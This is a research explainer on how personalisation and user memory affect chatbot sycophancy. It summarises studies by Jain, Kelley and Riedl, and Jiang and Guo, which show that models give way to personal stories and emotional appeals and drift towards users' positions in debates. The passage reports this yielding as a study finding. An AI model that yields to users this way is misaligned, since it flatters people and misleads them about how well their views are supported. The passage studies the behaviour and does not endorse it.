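Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves because they could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots. The students also weren't disputing a default. Still, the results suggest a drawback to remembering a cultural objection. A chatbot that keeps a note about a Nigerian user's family might give her more suitable job advice but be less likely to tell her when she has treated someone badly.

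Information about a user can make a model more or less likely to give way, depending on the task. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles. When giving personal advice, the models challenged the user's framing of the problem more often with a profile than without one. In debates, a profile made their replies more open to the user's side.

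Kelley and Riedl also had one Qwen model debate a copy of itself for ten rounds. The defending copy didn't change sides significantly more often when it was given a profile of its opponent, but it did when rebuttals were based on invented personal experiences. A cultural objection often includes a personal story, so it may be more persuasive than an abstract argument even when its reasoning is no better.

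### How far users and chatbots move each other

A user can remember a conversation after the model's concession is gone, so the more lasting effect might be on the user. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured effects on both the user and the model in an experiment with 266 Americans. Each participant had one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two-thirds debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against them. The rest read a statement opposing their view.

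On a five-point scale, the participants' opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points and the chatbot's by 1.19. When the chatbot had information about the participant, the figures were 0.93 and 1.48. People who only read a statement moved by 0.75, so debating with the chatbot changed opinions only slightly more than reading did. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation made both sides move more, but the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

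The chatbot usually moved towards the middle without switching sides. Emotional appeals and personal stories were the most likely to move it. Participants noticed the two positions coming closer together but underestimated by how much. A user could therefore mistake some of the chatbot's accommodation for independent support.

The researchers assigned GPT-4o the position it defended, so the chatbot's larger movement doesn't show how resistant its own defaults are to pushback. When it moved towards the participant, it may have been giving way or returning to the answer it would have given without instructions. Repeating the debates with the model defending its own first answers would distinguish between these explanations.
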